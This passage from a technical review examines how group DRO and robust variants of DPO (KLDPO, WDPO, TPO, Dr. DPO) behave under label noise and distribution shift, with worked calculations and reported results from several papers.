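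In the noise test, the target and validation sets were clean, but up to 40% of the other examples had wrong labels. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. Almost all of the mislabelled minority examples ended up with weights close to zero, and most of the correctly labelled ones got more weight than examples outside the minority groups. No test based on loss alone achieved this separation. The paper concludes that developers with a limited annotation budget should spend more of it on the quality of the target set. However, they have to know beforehand which groups belong in that set, and the method does not protect any group they leave out.

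## Experiments on group DRO when one group is noisier

In theory, group DRO favours the group with the most mislabelled examples, even though it can't single those examples out.

### A noisy majority and a clean minority

In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) built a small test of group DRO with one noisier group. Each example has two random features, and the correct label indicates whether their sum is positive. There are two majority groups of 450 training examples each and a minority group of 100. The same rule holds in all three groups, but they flipped 20% of the training labels in one majority group.

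Piratla and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which can't memorise the noisy group's flipped labels, so that group's loss stayed above the others. Group DRO ended up training on the noisy group alone and gave the clean minority no weight. Its worst-group loss on test data without flips was 0.35, averaged over six runs. Their own method reached 0.25, and its coefficients varied much less from run to run.

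The classifier's lower confidence alone could explain the loss of 0.35. Because every group follows the same rule, training on the noisy group still gives the right boundary. A logistic classifier with exactly that boundary and the confidence that best fits 20% flipped labels has a loss of about 0.36 on clean data. So the classifier probably made few extra mistakes, though neglecting a clean group would do more harm if that group followed a different rule.

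The same calculation gives about 0.23 for average-loss training, which ignores the groups and trains on 1,000 labels, 90 of them flipped. Piratla and colleagues didn't include average-loss training in this test. If the calculation is right, group DRO did worse than average-loss training would have, and the alternative method only made up the difference.

Piratla and colleagues repeated the test with a deep network trained to tell 0–4 from 5–9 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The groups had 4,900, 4,900 and 200 images, and this time they scrambled all the labels in one majority group. Worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with group DRO and 88.8% with their method. A network that learned only from scrambled labels would do no better than chance, so group DRO must have learned a good deal from the clean groups too. They used clean validation data to choose which version of each network to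 keep, which may have limited the damage.

### Weighting groups by how much they help the others

Their method, Common Gradient Descent (CGD), favours groups whose training also benefits the other groups. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of group $i$'s loss $\ell_i$. A small training step on group $i$ lowers group $j$'s loss roughly in proportion to the inner product of $g_i$ and $g_j$. CGD multiplies the weight of group $i$ by

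$$\exp\Big(\eta \sum_j \sqrt{\ell_i \ell_j}\,\cos(g_i, g_j)\Big)$$

at each step, where $\eta$ is a step size, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the gradients of different groups are unrelated, only the term $j = i$ remains. That term is $\ell_i$, and the rule becomes that of group DRO.

In the test with two features, the groups' gradients agree at first. Once the classifier's confidence matches the noise in the labels, following the noisy group's gradient lowers confidence, while following the clean groups' gradients raises it. If the noisy group's loss is then 0.59 and each clean group's is 0.27, the sum in the exponent is −0.21 for the noisy group and +0.14 for each clean group, so weight moves to the clean groups even though their losses are less than half as high.

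But a group that really holds different preferences also has a gradient that opposes the others. If two groups agree and a third wants the opposite, CGD can lower the third group's weight no matter how accurate its labels are. Piratla and colleagues prove that CGD converges to a stationary point of the average of the group losses, which guarantees nothing for the worst-off group.

They did test three groups with different rules, but the rules were not opposites. The groups' boundaries were 30 degrees apart, and one of the outer groups had only two training examples. Group DRO divided its weight between the outer groups, while CGD trained mostly on the middle one and had the lower worst-group loss (0.59 against 0.77). With two groups that have opposite preferences, there is no middle group to train on.

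Evidence from real data is weaker. On four of five evaluations from WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts, group DRO scored below average-loss training. Piratla and colleagues compare two of these datasets to their noise test. The first contains satellite images labeled by what they show, and the researchers expect label accuracy to vary by region. But its training groups are years, so noise that varies by region needn't make one group noisier than another. The second dataset, on poverty, is grouped by country, and its label quality varies between countries. However, group DRO's deficit on it (a worst-region correlation of 0.54 against 0.57 on regions seen in training) is smaller than the variation between runs.

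### Random flips on sentence pairs

In *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped labels in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain words like "never", so classifiers learn to treat them as a sign of contradiction. Each group combines a label with the presence or absence of a negation word.

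As on Waterbirds, if group DRO's groups are defined by the recorded labels, the small groups end up noisier even when annotators make mistakes at the same rate everywhere. There are 11,158 contradictions with a negation word but only 1,521 entailments (pairs where the second sentence follows from the first) with a negation word. If 10% of labels change, split equally between the other two classes, almost a third of the labels in the entailment group are wrong, compared with fewer than 2% in the contradiction group.

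Q-Diversity, the method Wu and colleagues propose, needs no group labels. A second network divides the examples into two groups, with a penalty that keeps the mix of labels similar in both. The method then creates extra training examples by blending minority examples with others. With flipped labels, Q-Diversity had higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO and average-loss training. JTT, which trains twice, did poorly even at low noise rates.

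The benefit may come from the penalty, because it stops the second network from forming a group out of one suspicious label. Blending could also reduce the effect of wrong labels. Wu and colleagues showed that blending helps on unaltered data, but they didn't test the penalty and blending separately under noise.

### Networks that can fit every label

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO can also fail without label noise. A large network can fit every training example in every group. All losses then approach zero, so the group weights have almost no effect on training. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent on CelebA and MultiNLI.

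| Dataset and training | Average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty on large parameters | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, worst-group accuracy on the training data was at least 99% for both methods on both datasets. The neglected groups did badly only on new examples. Group DRO helped once a strong penalty or early stopping prevented a perfect fit, because training then involved a trade-off between the groups' losses. Waterbirds is a partial exception. Even with standard training, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy on new examples, about 17 points more than average-loss training.

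Group DRO handles noisy groups badly with or without regularisation. Without it, the network memorises the flipped labels whatever the group weights are. The noisy group gains weight during training, but the weights stop changing when the losses vanish. With regularisation, the network can't memorise the flipped labels, so the noisy group keeps a higher loss and group DRO continues to increase its weight. Regularisation is also the condition under which group DRO protects a minority group.

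Early stopping is the safer form of regularisation in this respect, because it gives the noisy group's weight less time to grow.

Another adjustment from Sagawa and colleagues can help if the noisy group is large. It adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, because small groups tend to do worse on new data than on training data. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. In Piratla and colleagues' test with two features, it would add $0.1C$ to the clean minority's loss and $0.047C$ to the noisy majority's. By the calculation above, group DRO's solution in that test has a training loss of about 0.56 on the noisy group and 0.36 on the minority, so the minority would start to receive weight once $C$ exceeds about 3.8. That is within the range of 0 to 5 that Sagawa and colleagues searched. If the noisy group is the smaller one, the adjustment gives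 it even more weight.

Fixed weights avoid the problem because they don't depend on the loss. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. But on MultiNLI, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, slightly worse than training on the average loss and far below group DRO's 77.7%.

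### Group DRO without added noise

Delzer and Bender (2026) report in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that group DRO still helps when the labels are uncorrupted. They started from image classifiers that relied on a misleading feature, such as the colour cast of one hospital's tissue scans, and continued training with group DRO and the true group labels. Eight of their nine tests had 800 training images, with eight in each minority group.

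Average accuracy across the groups rose in all nine tests, by 0.3 to 17.3 points. Worst-group accuracy rose in eight, for example from 9.2% to 53.9% on one version of the tissue scans. But newer methods that use explanations of the classifier's decisions did better most of the time.

Seven of the nine classifiers fitted their training images perfectly before group DRO began. Delzer and Bender suspect that this limited the gains, since near-zero losses produce only tiny updates. They also point to the small minority groups, which may not represent new images well.

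### Errors in the group labels

So far the group labels have been correct. Random errors in the labels mix the groups, which brings their average losses closer together. For two groups of equal size with a fraction $\rho$ of group labels wrong in each, the gap between their losses shrinks by a factor of $1-2\rho$. The smaller gap reduces the extra weight group DRO gives to a noisy group, but it equally weakens the protection of a neglected one.

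Errors in group labels affect small groups more, because a few members of a large group wrongly assigned to a small one can outnumber its real members. Delzer and Bender estimated group labels by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each decision. In one dataset of 1,000 faces, a minority group had ten members. The clustering assigned 30 faces to it, and only 20% of them belonged there.

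The effect on group DRO varied widely. On one version of the tissue scans, worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with true group labels and 38.6% with estimated ones, below the uncorrected classifier's 42.1%. On the faces, it was 4.8% with true labels and 40.8% with the poor estimates. Better group labels can't have caused the lower accuracy, which Delzer and Bender attribute to the choice of the final model. That choice depended on two validation images per minority group.

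Sagawa and colleagues had a much larger dataset and saw milder effects. In defining the groups for CelebA, they replaced gender, the misleading feature, with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, for a total of 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training with the correct groups and 37.8% when minimizing average loss. A rough substitute for the real groups can therefore preserve most of the benefit if there is enough data.

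Some people may not disclose their group at all. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) handles this by considering every way of filling in the missing labels that roughly matches the known group sizes, and training against the one with the highest worst-group loss. If the true assignment is among them, this loss is an upper bound on the true worst-group loss.

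But filling in the labels this way lets the adversary choose individual examples again. If all group labels are missing and the group sizes are known exactly, the adversary does the most harm by assigning the highest-loss examples to the smallest group. The objective then becomes CVaR, with $\alpha$ equal to that group's share of the data.

When only some group labels are known, the same problem occurs to a lesser degree. If a group makes up 10% of the data and half of all group labels are missing, the adversary can fill the missing half of the group with unlabeled examples equal to 5% of the data. If 10% of the preference labels are also flipped, the flipped examples without a group label make up 5% of the data too. When those examples have the highest losses, the adversary selects all of them, and 55% of the preference labels in the group it assembles are wrong, compared with 10% in the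 real group.

### Subtracting a reference model's loss

Minimax regret would correct for unequal noise, but each group's lowest attainable loss is hard to compute. A cheaper substitute subtracts the loss of a model that someone has already trained:

$$\text{excess}_g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim g}\big[\ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta_{\text{ref}}; z)\big].$$

For DPO, this has to be a separate model trained on the preferences, not the frozen reference model in DPO's own loss.

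In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to language models. Some topics are harder to predict than others, and with ordinary losses, worst-case training concentrated almost entirely on difficult ones such as long news stories. They sorted sentences into topics automatically and, for each topic, fitted a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. They subtracted this simple model's average loss on the topic from the main model's loss. The method still works if this baseline is far above the best attainable loss, as long as it is too high by the same amount for every topic.

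The training data were 10% restaurant and business reviews and 90% news. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 43 on reviews after ordinary training on this mixture and 32 after training on reviews alone. Worst-case training over topics with the baseline lowered perplexity by 5.5 points relative to ordinary training. This gain reflects the combined effect of the whole method, including the grouping into topics.

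In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used excess loss to choose the mix of data sources for training large language models. They trained a small reference model in the ordinary way, then trained a second small model with group DRO on each source's excess loss. They used the second model's group weights, averaged over training, to set the mix for a much larger model. With 22 sources and a final model of 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on a set of question-answering and similar tasks rose by 6.5 points, and the model matched the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps.

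The unequal losses in both studies came from text that is naturally hard to predict, not from wrong labels. But Piratla and colleagues' two-feature test is simple enough that we can calculate the correction's effect on it, assuming unlimited data and the right boundary.

| Objective | Loss on clean data |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | 0.36 |
| Average loss | 0.23 |
| Group DRO on excess loss, one reference trained on all the data | 0.23 |
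| Group DRO on excess loss, separate reference for each group | 0.17 |

Using a single reference gives no improvement over average-loss training. The reference has zero excess loss in every group, so a model can do better only by beating it in all groups at once. No model can do this because the reference already minimises the average loss, so the best solution is a copy of the reference. Separate references avoid the problem because each gives the loss attainable when a model only has to fit that group. They require enough data in every group, which is hardest to get for small groups.

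DoReMi uses a single reference model, and its results depend on which one. On a dataset with eight sources, Xie and colleagues first trained the reference on equal amounts of each, and the resulting weights did no better than equal weights. When they trained a new reference on data mixed by those resulting weights and repeated the procedure, the new weights matched ones that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

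Their algorithm also clips negative differences to zero, separately for every token (a word or part of one), because group DRO needs losses that aren't negative. This can make the average excess loss positive when it should be zero. If two models are equally good on average but their losses on single tokens differ randomly, with a standard deviation of $s$, the average after clipping is about $0.4s$. The algorithm then gives more weight to sources where the two models' losses differ more erratically, even when there is no more to learn from them.

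With preference data, the most damaging reference model would be one that fits the same minority poorly as ordinary training does. Suppose the loss on a clean minority could fall to 0.20, but the reference reaches only 0.45. A model with a loss of 0.40 on that group then has an excess loss of −0.05 and appears to need no further training on it. If both models are at the floor of 0.50 on a noisy group, that group's excess is zero, so the adversary still shifts weight toward it.

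If the reference has memorised its training pairs, the method reduces to group DRO, and the same happens with minimax regret. One remedy is to train two references on separate halves of the data and use each to score the other half.

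## Experiments on worst-case preference training under shift

The best argument for worst-case preference training is that it can protect users the developer didn't foresee, without extra data and with only small changes to an existing training program. Several research teams, using different uncertainty sets, report that it outperforms DPO under shift on language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

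The danger from noise also depends on how many wrong labels the adversary can upweight. If nearly all labels are correct, a badly fitted pair probably reflects a neglected preference or a hard case, and giving it more weight is what the method is meant to do. Most of the experiments below used a reward model as the annotator, so they may be close to this favourable case.

### How KLDPO and WDPO work

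Xu and colleagues named their two robust versions of DPO, KLDPO and WDPO, after the KL and Wasserstein sets. KLDPO weights each pair in a batch in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, the KL weight derived earlier, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. It subtracts the batch's mean loss $\bar\ell$ from every loss before computing the weights, but this doesn't change the result because KLDPO then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

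Large models train on several GPUs, each holding only a few pairs. Xu and colleagues therefore gather the losses from all GPUs, so that $\bar\ell$ covers the full batch of 64 pairs in their smallest experiment and 128 in the others. They don't state whether they also rescale the weights over the full batch. If each GPU rescales its own weights, the extra weight goes to the worst pair on each GPU instead of the worst pairs in the whole batch.

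WDPO replaces the Wasserstein adversary with a penalty. When the uncertainty set is small and the dataset large, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell_i + \rho_0\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i \|\nabla_z \ell_i\|^2},$$

where $\nabla_z \ell_i$ measures how quickly the loss changes as the example moves. Text can't move continuously, so Xu and colleagues take this gradient with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. In practice they also drop the square root, so each pair simply contributes $\ell_i + \rho_0\|\nabla_z \ell_i\|^2$.

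The penalty doesn't concentrate weight on badly fitted pairs the way KL does. By the chain rule, $\|\nabla_z\ell\|$ equals $\sigma(-m)\,\|\nabla_z m\|$, where $m$ is the margin. For pairs equally sensitive to wording, the penalty's extra pull toward a higher margin is proportional to $\sigma(-m)^2\sigma(m)$. This pull is largest at a margin of about −0.7 and fades to zero for pairs that the model fits very badly. The pull is 7.4 times as strong at a margin of −2 as at +2, the same ratio as in plain DPO. A KL adversary at $\tau = 1$ raises that ratio to 55.

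WDPO is therefore less likely to amplify flipped labels, but it also protects against fewer kinds of shift. The exact Wasserstein set includes populations that prefer the other response to the same prompt. The embedding gradient describes only small changes to the text, so the practical version of WDPO does not directly protect against such a reversal.

### Shifting the reward

The first test used a small classifier as the annotator. It scores how strongly a text expresses each of five emotions. Xu and colleagues had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, write two continuations of each prompt, and labelled the pairs by the mixed reward

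$$\alpha \times \text{anger} + (1-\alpha)\times\text{fear}.$$

They trained at $\alpha = 0.1$, where fear counts for most of the reward, and evaluated the models at values from 0 to 1. DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the evaluation moved toward anger. KLDPO (with $\tau$ between 0.5 and 1) and WDPO stayed roughly level and overtook DPO under shift. A second version, which multiplied powers of the two scores instead of adding them, gave the same pattern.

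This is the intended trade-off of worst-case training, a small loss without shift for a large gain with it. Stable scores don't prove that the models learned anything about anger, though, because a model that stays close to its starting point also favours neither emotion strongly, as the worst-case solution does in the bereavement example.

The emotion test may have included a lot of random noise. The paper's main text describes drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry model, while its appendix describes choosing the winner by the mixed score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so random draws would favour the lower-scoring text at least 27% of the time, even with the largest possible difference in scores. KLDPO's mild weights worked despite heavy noise if the labels were drawn at random, but the data had no noise of this kind if the higher-scoring text always won.

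The second test used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 qualities such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues generated two responses per prompt with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and labelled each pair using the average of the scores for two qualities. They tried three combinations of qualities and evaluated each trained model on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five measures for every combination.

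In one of the three cases, the robust methods beat DPO on correctness and helpfulness, the same qualities that the training reward combined. Protection against shift can't explain that part of the result. The robust methods may have optimised the reward more effectively or overfitted less during the four passes through the data.

### The leaderboard results

For the third test, Xu and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt and used the ones ArmoRM scored highest and lowest as the chosen and rejected responses. They evaluated the trained models on six public benchmarks, which cover following instructions (IFEval), mixed reasoning (BBH), hard mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning about long stories (MuSR) and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro). The table gives the scores of the two larger Llama models, out of a maximum of 1.

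| Benchmark | 3B, DPO | 3B, WDPO | 3B, KLDPO, $\tau = 0.005$ | 8B, DPO | 8B, KLDPO, $\tau = 0.005$ | 8B, KLDPO, $\tau = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| BBH | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| MATH | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| GPQA | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| MuSR | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
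| MMLU-Pro | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

KLDPO's gains in instruction following and mathematics are large. Its main decline is on MuSR, where the 8B model's score fell from 0.44 to 0.34 at $\tau = 0.005$. Most of the drop came from two of the three MuSR tasks: tracking where people believe objects are (0.40 to 0.26) and assigning people to teams (0.35 to 0.24).

The DPO scores look low compared with those of Jian and Yang, who report 75.4% on IFEval and 19.5% on MATH for the same 8B model after ordinary DPO. The comparison is rough because they trained on different prompts, for one pass instead of two, and with $\beta = 0.1$ instead of 0.01. But it suggests that DPO made the model worse at mathematics in the earlier experiment, and that KLDPO scored higher largely because it did less damage. Scores from before preference training would settle the question, but Xu and colleagues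 don't report them. The benchmarks also measure abilities, so they can't show whether users with unusual preferences were better off.

### Very low temperatures and very clean labels

At $\tau = 0.005$, a loss gap of 0.05 changes a pair's weight by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The low $\beta$ partly offsets this by keeping all the losses close to 0.69. Near a margin of 0, a loss gap of 0.05 requires a margin gap of 0.1, so with $\beta = 0.01$ the log-probability ratios must differ by 10. Over a 500-token response, that is only 0.02 per token, so gaps of this size are easy to reach.

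Suppose the losses in a batch of 128 pairs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the rescaling covers the whole batch, the worst pair will usually get more than half of the total weight. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the batch will contain about 13 flipped pairs, and once the model has learned the correct ordering, one of them will very likely be the worst pair.

The theory for KLDPO gives no useful guarantee at such temperatures. Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters converge to those of the ideal robust model, with an error of order $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ training pairs. Halving the error takes 16 times as many pairs, versus 4 times for DPO. For KLDPO, the required number of pairs also grows in proportion to $e^{L/\lambda}$, where $L$ is the largest possible loss and $\lambda$ is a lower bound on the temperature. With $L = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, this factor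 exceeds $10^{60}$.

KLDPO could still work in practice because the researchers built each preference pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which avoids most ranking errors. Suppose a reward model's score is a response's true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. The score then misranks two randomly chosen responses 25% of the time, but the highest-scoring of ten responses is truly worse than the lowest-scoring one only about 3% of the time.

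ArmoRM's labels still contain systematic errors, such as a reward model's bias toward long answers. But a language model can learn a consistent error, and the affected pairs then have a low loss and get little extra weight. Pairs that people mislabel at random keep a high loss for longer, so we can't infer from good results with KLDPO on ArmoRM's labels how it would perform on ordinary human annotations.

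### Total variation and prompt shift

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) want a model to keep its quality when users write different prompts. They use a total-variation set, in which the adversary may move at most a share $\rho$ of the total weight. The adversary does the most damage by moving this weight from the best-fitted pairs to the single worst-fitted one.

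With $\rho = 0.1$ and a batch of 64, the worst pair's share rises from 1.6% to 11.6%, and the six or so best-fitted pairs get no weight. In the earlier dataset of 100 pairs, the flipped labels' share would double from 10% to 20%, much less than the 42% under KL at $\tau = 1$, but the minority's share would stay at 10%.

The algorithm finds the worst-case weights separately for each batch, so it is milder than the objective it approximates, as is also true of CVaR computed on small batches. Mandal and colleagues bound the difference by a term of order $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ for a batch of $n$ pairs.

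The method targets prompts, but in DPO and reward-model training its adversary weights whole examples. Giving a prompt more weight also gives its label more weight, so examples with flipped labels gain weight just as they do in other robust versions of DPO.

In the later reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes new responses, and the adversary gives more weight to prompts where the learned reward, minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model, is low. No human label enters these weights directly, so a flipped label matters only if it has distorted the reward model. However, the weights can also depend on arbitrary offsets in the reward model, because preference pairs determine only the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the reward for every response to one prompt leaves the fit unchanged but causes the adversary to give that prompt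 less weight.

Mandal and colleagues trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on the large Unified-Feedback collection and evaluated them on two other datasets. They report that robust training made the reward models more accurate on average, with a marked gain on reasoning, and that it also improved DPO and reinforcement learning. They present wrong labels as a separate problem, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) address with Dr. DPO in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. Moving between datasets can change the prompts, responses and annotators at once, so better transfer doesn't show which of these differences the extra weight helped with.

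### Group-robust DPO

Ramesh and colleagues' group-robust version of DPO, which they call GRPO (unrelated to the reinforcement-learning algorithm of the same name), divides each pair's loss by its group's share of the data before updating the group's weight. Individual labels can therefore matter a great deal in small groups. With a step size of 0.01 and a group that has 2% of the data, a flipped pair with a loss of 2.13 multiplies the group's weight by $e^{0.01 \times 50 \times 2.13}$, or 2.9, before rescaling. A well-fitted pair with a loss of 0.13 multiplies it by 1.07. These jumps average out over many draws if the group has many pairs, but not if training keeps revisiting the same few.

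Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey data about global opinions. They report that, compared with non-robust training, it improved performance for the worst-off groups, reduced differences in loss between groups and raised accuracy. Survey data is a more realistic test of minority preferences than a change in an artificial reward, because the groups may want different answers to the same question.

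However, smaller differences in loss aren't always desirable. If the training pairs record individual answers, a country whose people disagree with each other has a higher irreducible loss than one where most people agree. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case objective can be too conservative and lower average performance, and also explore a compromise between it and average-loss training.

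They also prove that building the worst case into learning the reward leads to the same loss as building it into optimising the language model against that reward.

### TPO: three adversaries

TPO, the method of Jian and Yang, gives a separate, limited adversary to each of three kinds of shift.

The group adversary can move at most a share $\rho^\omega$ of the total weight between groups. With $\rho^\omega = 0.1$, a noisy group with 10% of the data can get at most 20% of the weight, whereas in group-robust DPO its weight can keep growing. The prompt adversary shifts the prompt's embeddings slightly in the direction that raises the loss, without changing either response.

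The preference adversary may flip each label with a probability of up to $\rho$. Flipping a label changes the loss from $-\log\sigma(m)$ to $-\log\sigma(-m)$, which is higher by exactly $m$. The adversary therefore flips only labels the model agrees with, and the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(m) + \rho\max(m, 0).$$

For a correctly labelled pair considered alone, the best margin is now $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ instead of infinity. This discourages overconfidence without increasing the loss on badly fitted pairs, but it doesn't correct for existing errors. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of otherwise identical pairs already have flipped labels, training gives the same margin as DPO would at an error rate of $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\rho$. With one label in nine flipped and $\rho = 0.1$, that rate is one in five, and the model's confidence in the better response falls from 89% to 80%.

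Jian and Yang tested TPO on a new version of the emotion benchmark. They sampled eight texts per prompt, paired the best with the worst, and discarded pairs with nearly equal scores. The preference shift changed the reward from 80% fear and 20% anger to 20% fear and 80% anger. The group shift changed the proportions of six clusters of similar examples, and the prompt shift replaced at most one word with a synonym. They chose most settings by accuracy on unshifted validation data, so the test shifts did not influence those choices. The table gives average accuracy (%) for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

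| Training method | No shift | Group | Prompt | Preference | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| TPO, group part only | 84.9 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| TPO, prompt part only | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| TPO, preference part only | 85.6 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| TPO, all parts | 87.0 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 |

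The full method did best under every shift. But against preference shift, the prompt part alone helped more than the part designed for that shift, which gained only 0.4 points over DPO. The group part alone, which is equivalent to group-robust DPO, helped against group shift but not preference shift. So most of the protection came from making the model less sensitive to wording rather than from giving more weight to high-loss groups.

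The preference shift was also mild. DPO still ordered 82.9% of the pairs correctly after fear and anger swapped weights. If the shift had reversed users' preferences in most pairs, DPO's accuracy would have fallen below 50%. A text that expresses neither emotion scores badly under both mixtures, which probably explains why the two rewards so often ranked pairs the same way.

WDPO's advantage over DPO did not carry over to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Under the preference shift, WDPO reached 85.3%, compared with 86.9% for DPO and 88.3% for TPO. TPO's worst-group accuracy under that shift was 81.3%, no better than DPO's 81.4%. Jian and Yang did not retest KLDPO.

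On larger models, it is harder to tell robustness apart from generally better training. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, TPO beat DPO by an average of 5.2 points on the four shifted tests, but also by 5.3 points without shift. The results for a Qwen model of the same size are better evidence of robustness, with gains over DPO of 4.0 points under shift and 1.1 without.

### Shift and wrong labels in the same test

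Jian and Yang also flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels, either at random or on the pairs with the largest difference in reward. All methods lost accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose. TPO generally did better than DPO on random flips but worse than rDPO, a method designed to correct for them. TPO did better than the other methods on targeted flips at the higher rates.

This experiment doesn't show how a robust method performs under noise and shift together. The test pairs came from the clean benchmark without an added shift, and TPO ran with its group and prompt parts switched off. The group part is the only one that raises weights when losses are high, so the experiment left out the mechanism that could amplify wrong labels.

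Xu and colleagues did not deliberately flip labels in any of their three tests. Only the emotion test may have combined a known shift with heavy random noise, and only if they drew its labels at random. Neither they nor Jian and Yang examined which pairs received the extra weight, so their results don't show whether the weight went to neglected preferences, hard cases or mistakes.

Such a test would be easy to run on the emotion benchmark, because the reward gives the correct label for every pair. One could flip a tenth of the training labels, train mostly on fear, evaluate mostly on anger, and record the flipped pairs' share of the weight at each step. Running KLDPO at both $\tau = 1$ and $\tau = 0.005$ would show whether the low temperatures that worked with ArmoRM's labels still work when some labels are wrong. The test should measure loss as well as accuracy, since accuracy depends only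 on the ordering of the responses and would not reveal a collapse in the model's confidence.

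## Experiments on preference training with flipped labels

Researchers usually test how a training method handles wrong annotations by flipping a random share of the training labels, then evaluating the model on unflipped labels. Several methods that do well in this test are called "distributionally robust", as is KLDPO, but the name doesn't indicate whether a method gives badly fitted pairs more or less weight.

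### The direction of Dr. DPO's weights

Dr. DPO uses a KL set, like KLDPO, and Wu and colleagues describe it as optimising against the worst case. In the usual DRO formula the adversary maximises a loss. Wu and colleagues keep the maximum but put the log-likelihood $-\ell$ in the loss's place, and the log-likelihood is high when the model fits a pair well. The maximising distribution is therefore the one that suits the model best, and its weights are

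$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}}{\frac1n\sum_j e^{-\ell_j/\beta'}},$$

where $\beta'$ is a temperature, by default 1. KLDPO's weights have a plus sign in the exponent.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the weights with two pairs, one with a correct label and a loss of 0.1, the other with a flipped label and a loss of 1.0. At $\beta' = 0.1$ the correct pair gets a weight of 2.0 and the flipped pair 0.0. A KL adversary at the same temperature would give them 0.0 and 2.0. Wu and colleagues' weights are therefore favourable reweighting, the optimistic objective from the theory of outliers, although the method's name suggests a pessimistic one. Others share this confusion. Kim and colleagues, for example, describe KLDPO as an extension of the same approach.

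In the dataset of 100 pairs, Dr. DPO at $\beta' = 1$ cuts the flipped pairs' share of the weight from 10% to 1.6% and the minority's share from 10% to 5%.

The minority can do much worse than that when nothing in the prompts sets it apart. Take a set of similar pairs on which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the votes goes against the majority, and let the model set their common margin freely. For $\beta' > 1$, Dr. DPO settles at

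$$m = \frac{\beta'}{\beta'-1}\,\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The KL adversary shrank this margin by a factor of $\tau/(1+\tau)$, whereas Dr. DPO enlarges it. At $\beta' = 1$ the margin has no upper bound, because the objective depends only on the average probability that the model gives to the recorded choices, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on the majority choice. This is ideal if the dissenting votes are errors. But given enough training, it also turns a genuine 51–49 split into near certainty, where ordinary DPO would give the two responses almost equal probability.

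Wu and colleagues also state a theorem that the loss under an ideal distribution, with correctly ranked pairs, is at most Dr. DPO's loss plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. But the proof gives an upper bound on the expected log-likelihood, which is a lower bound on the loss, so it doesn't limit how badly the model can do under that distribution.

### Dr. DPO on the Anthropic HH dataset

The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and the Anthropic HH dataset. Anthropic HH contains about 170,000 dialogues in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs on which the model's margin agrees with the recorded choice. The columns give the share of training labels that Wu and colleagues flipped.

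| Training method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |

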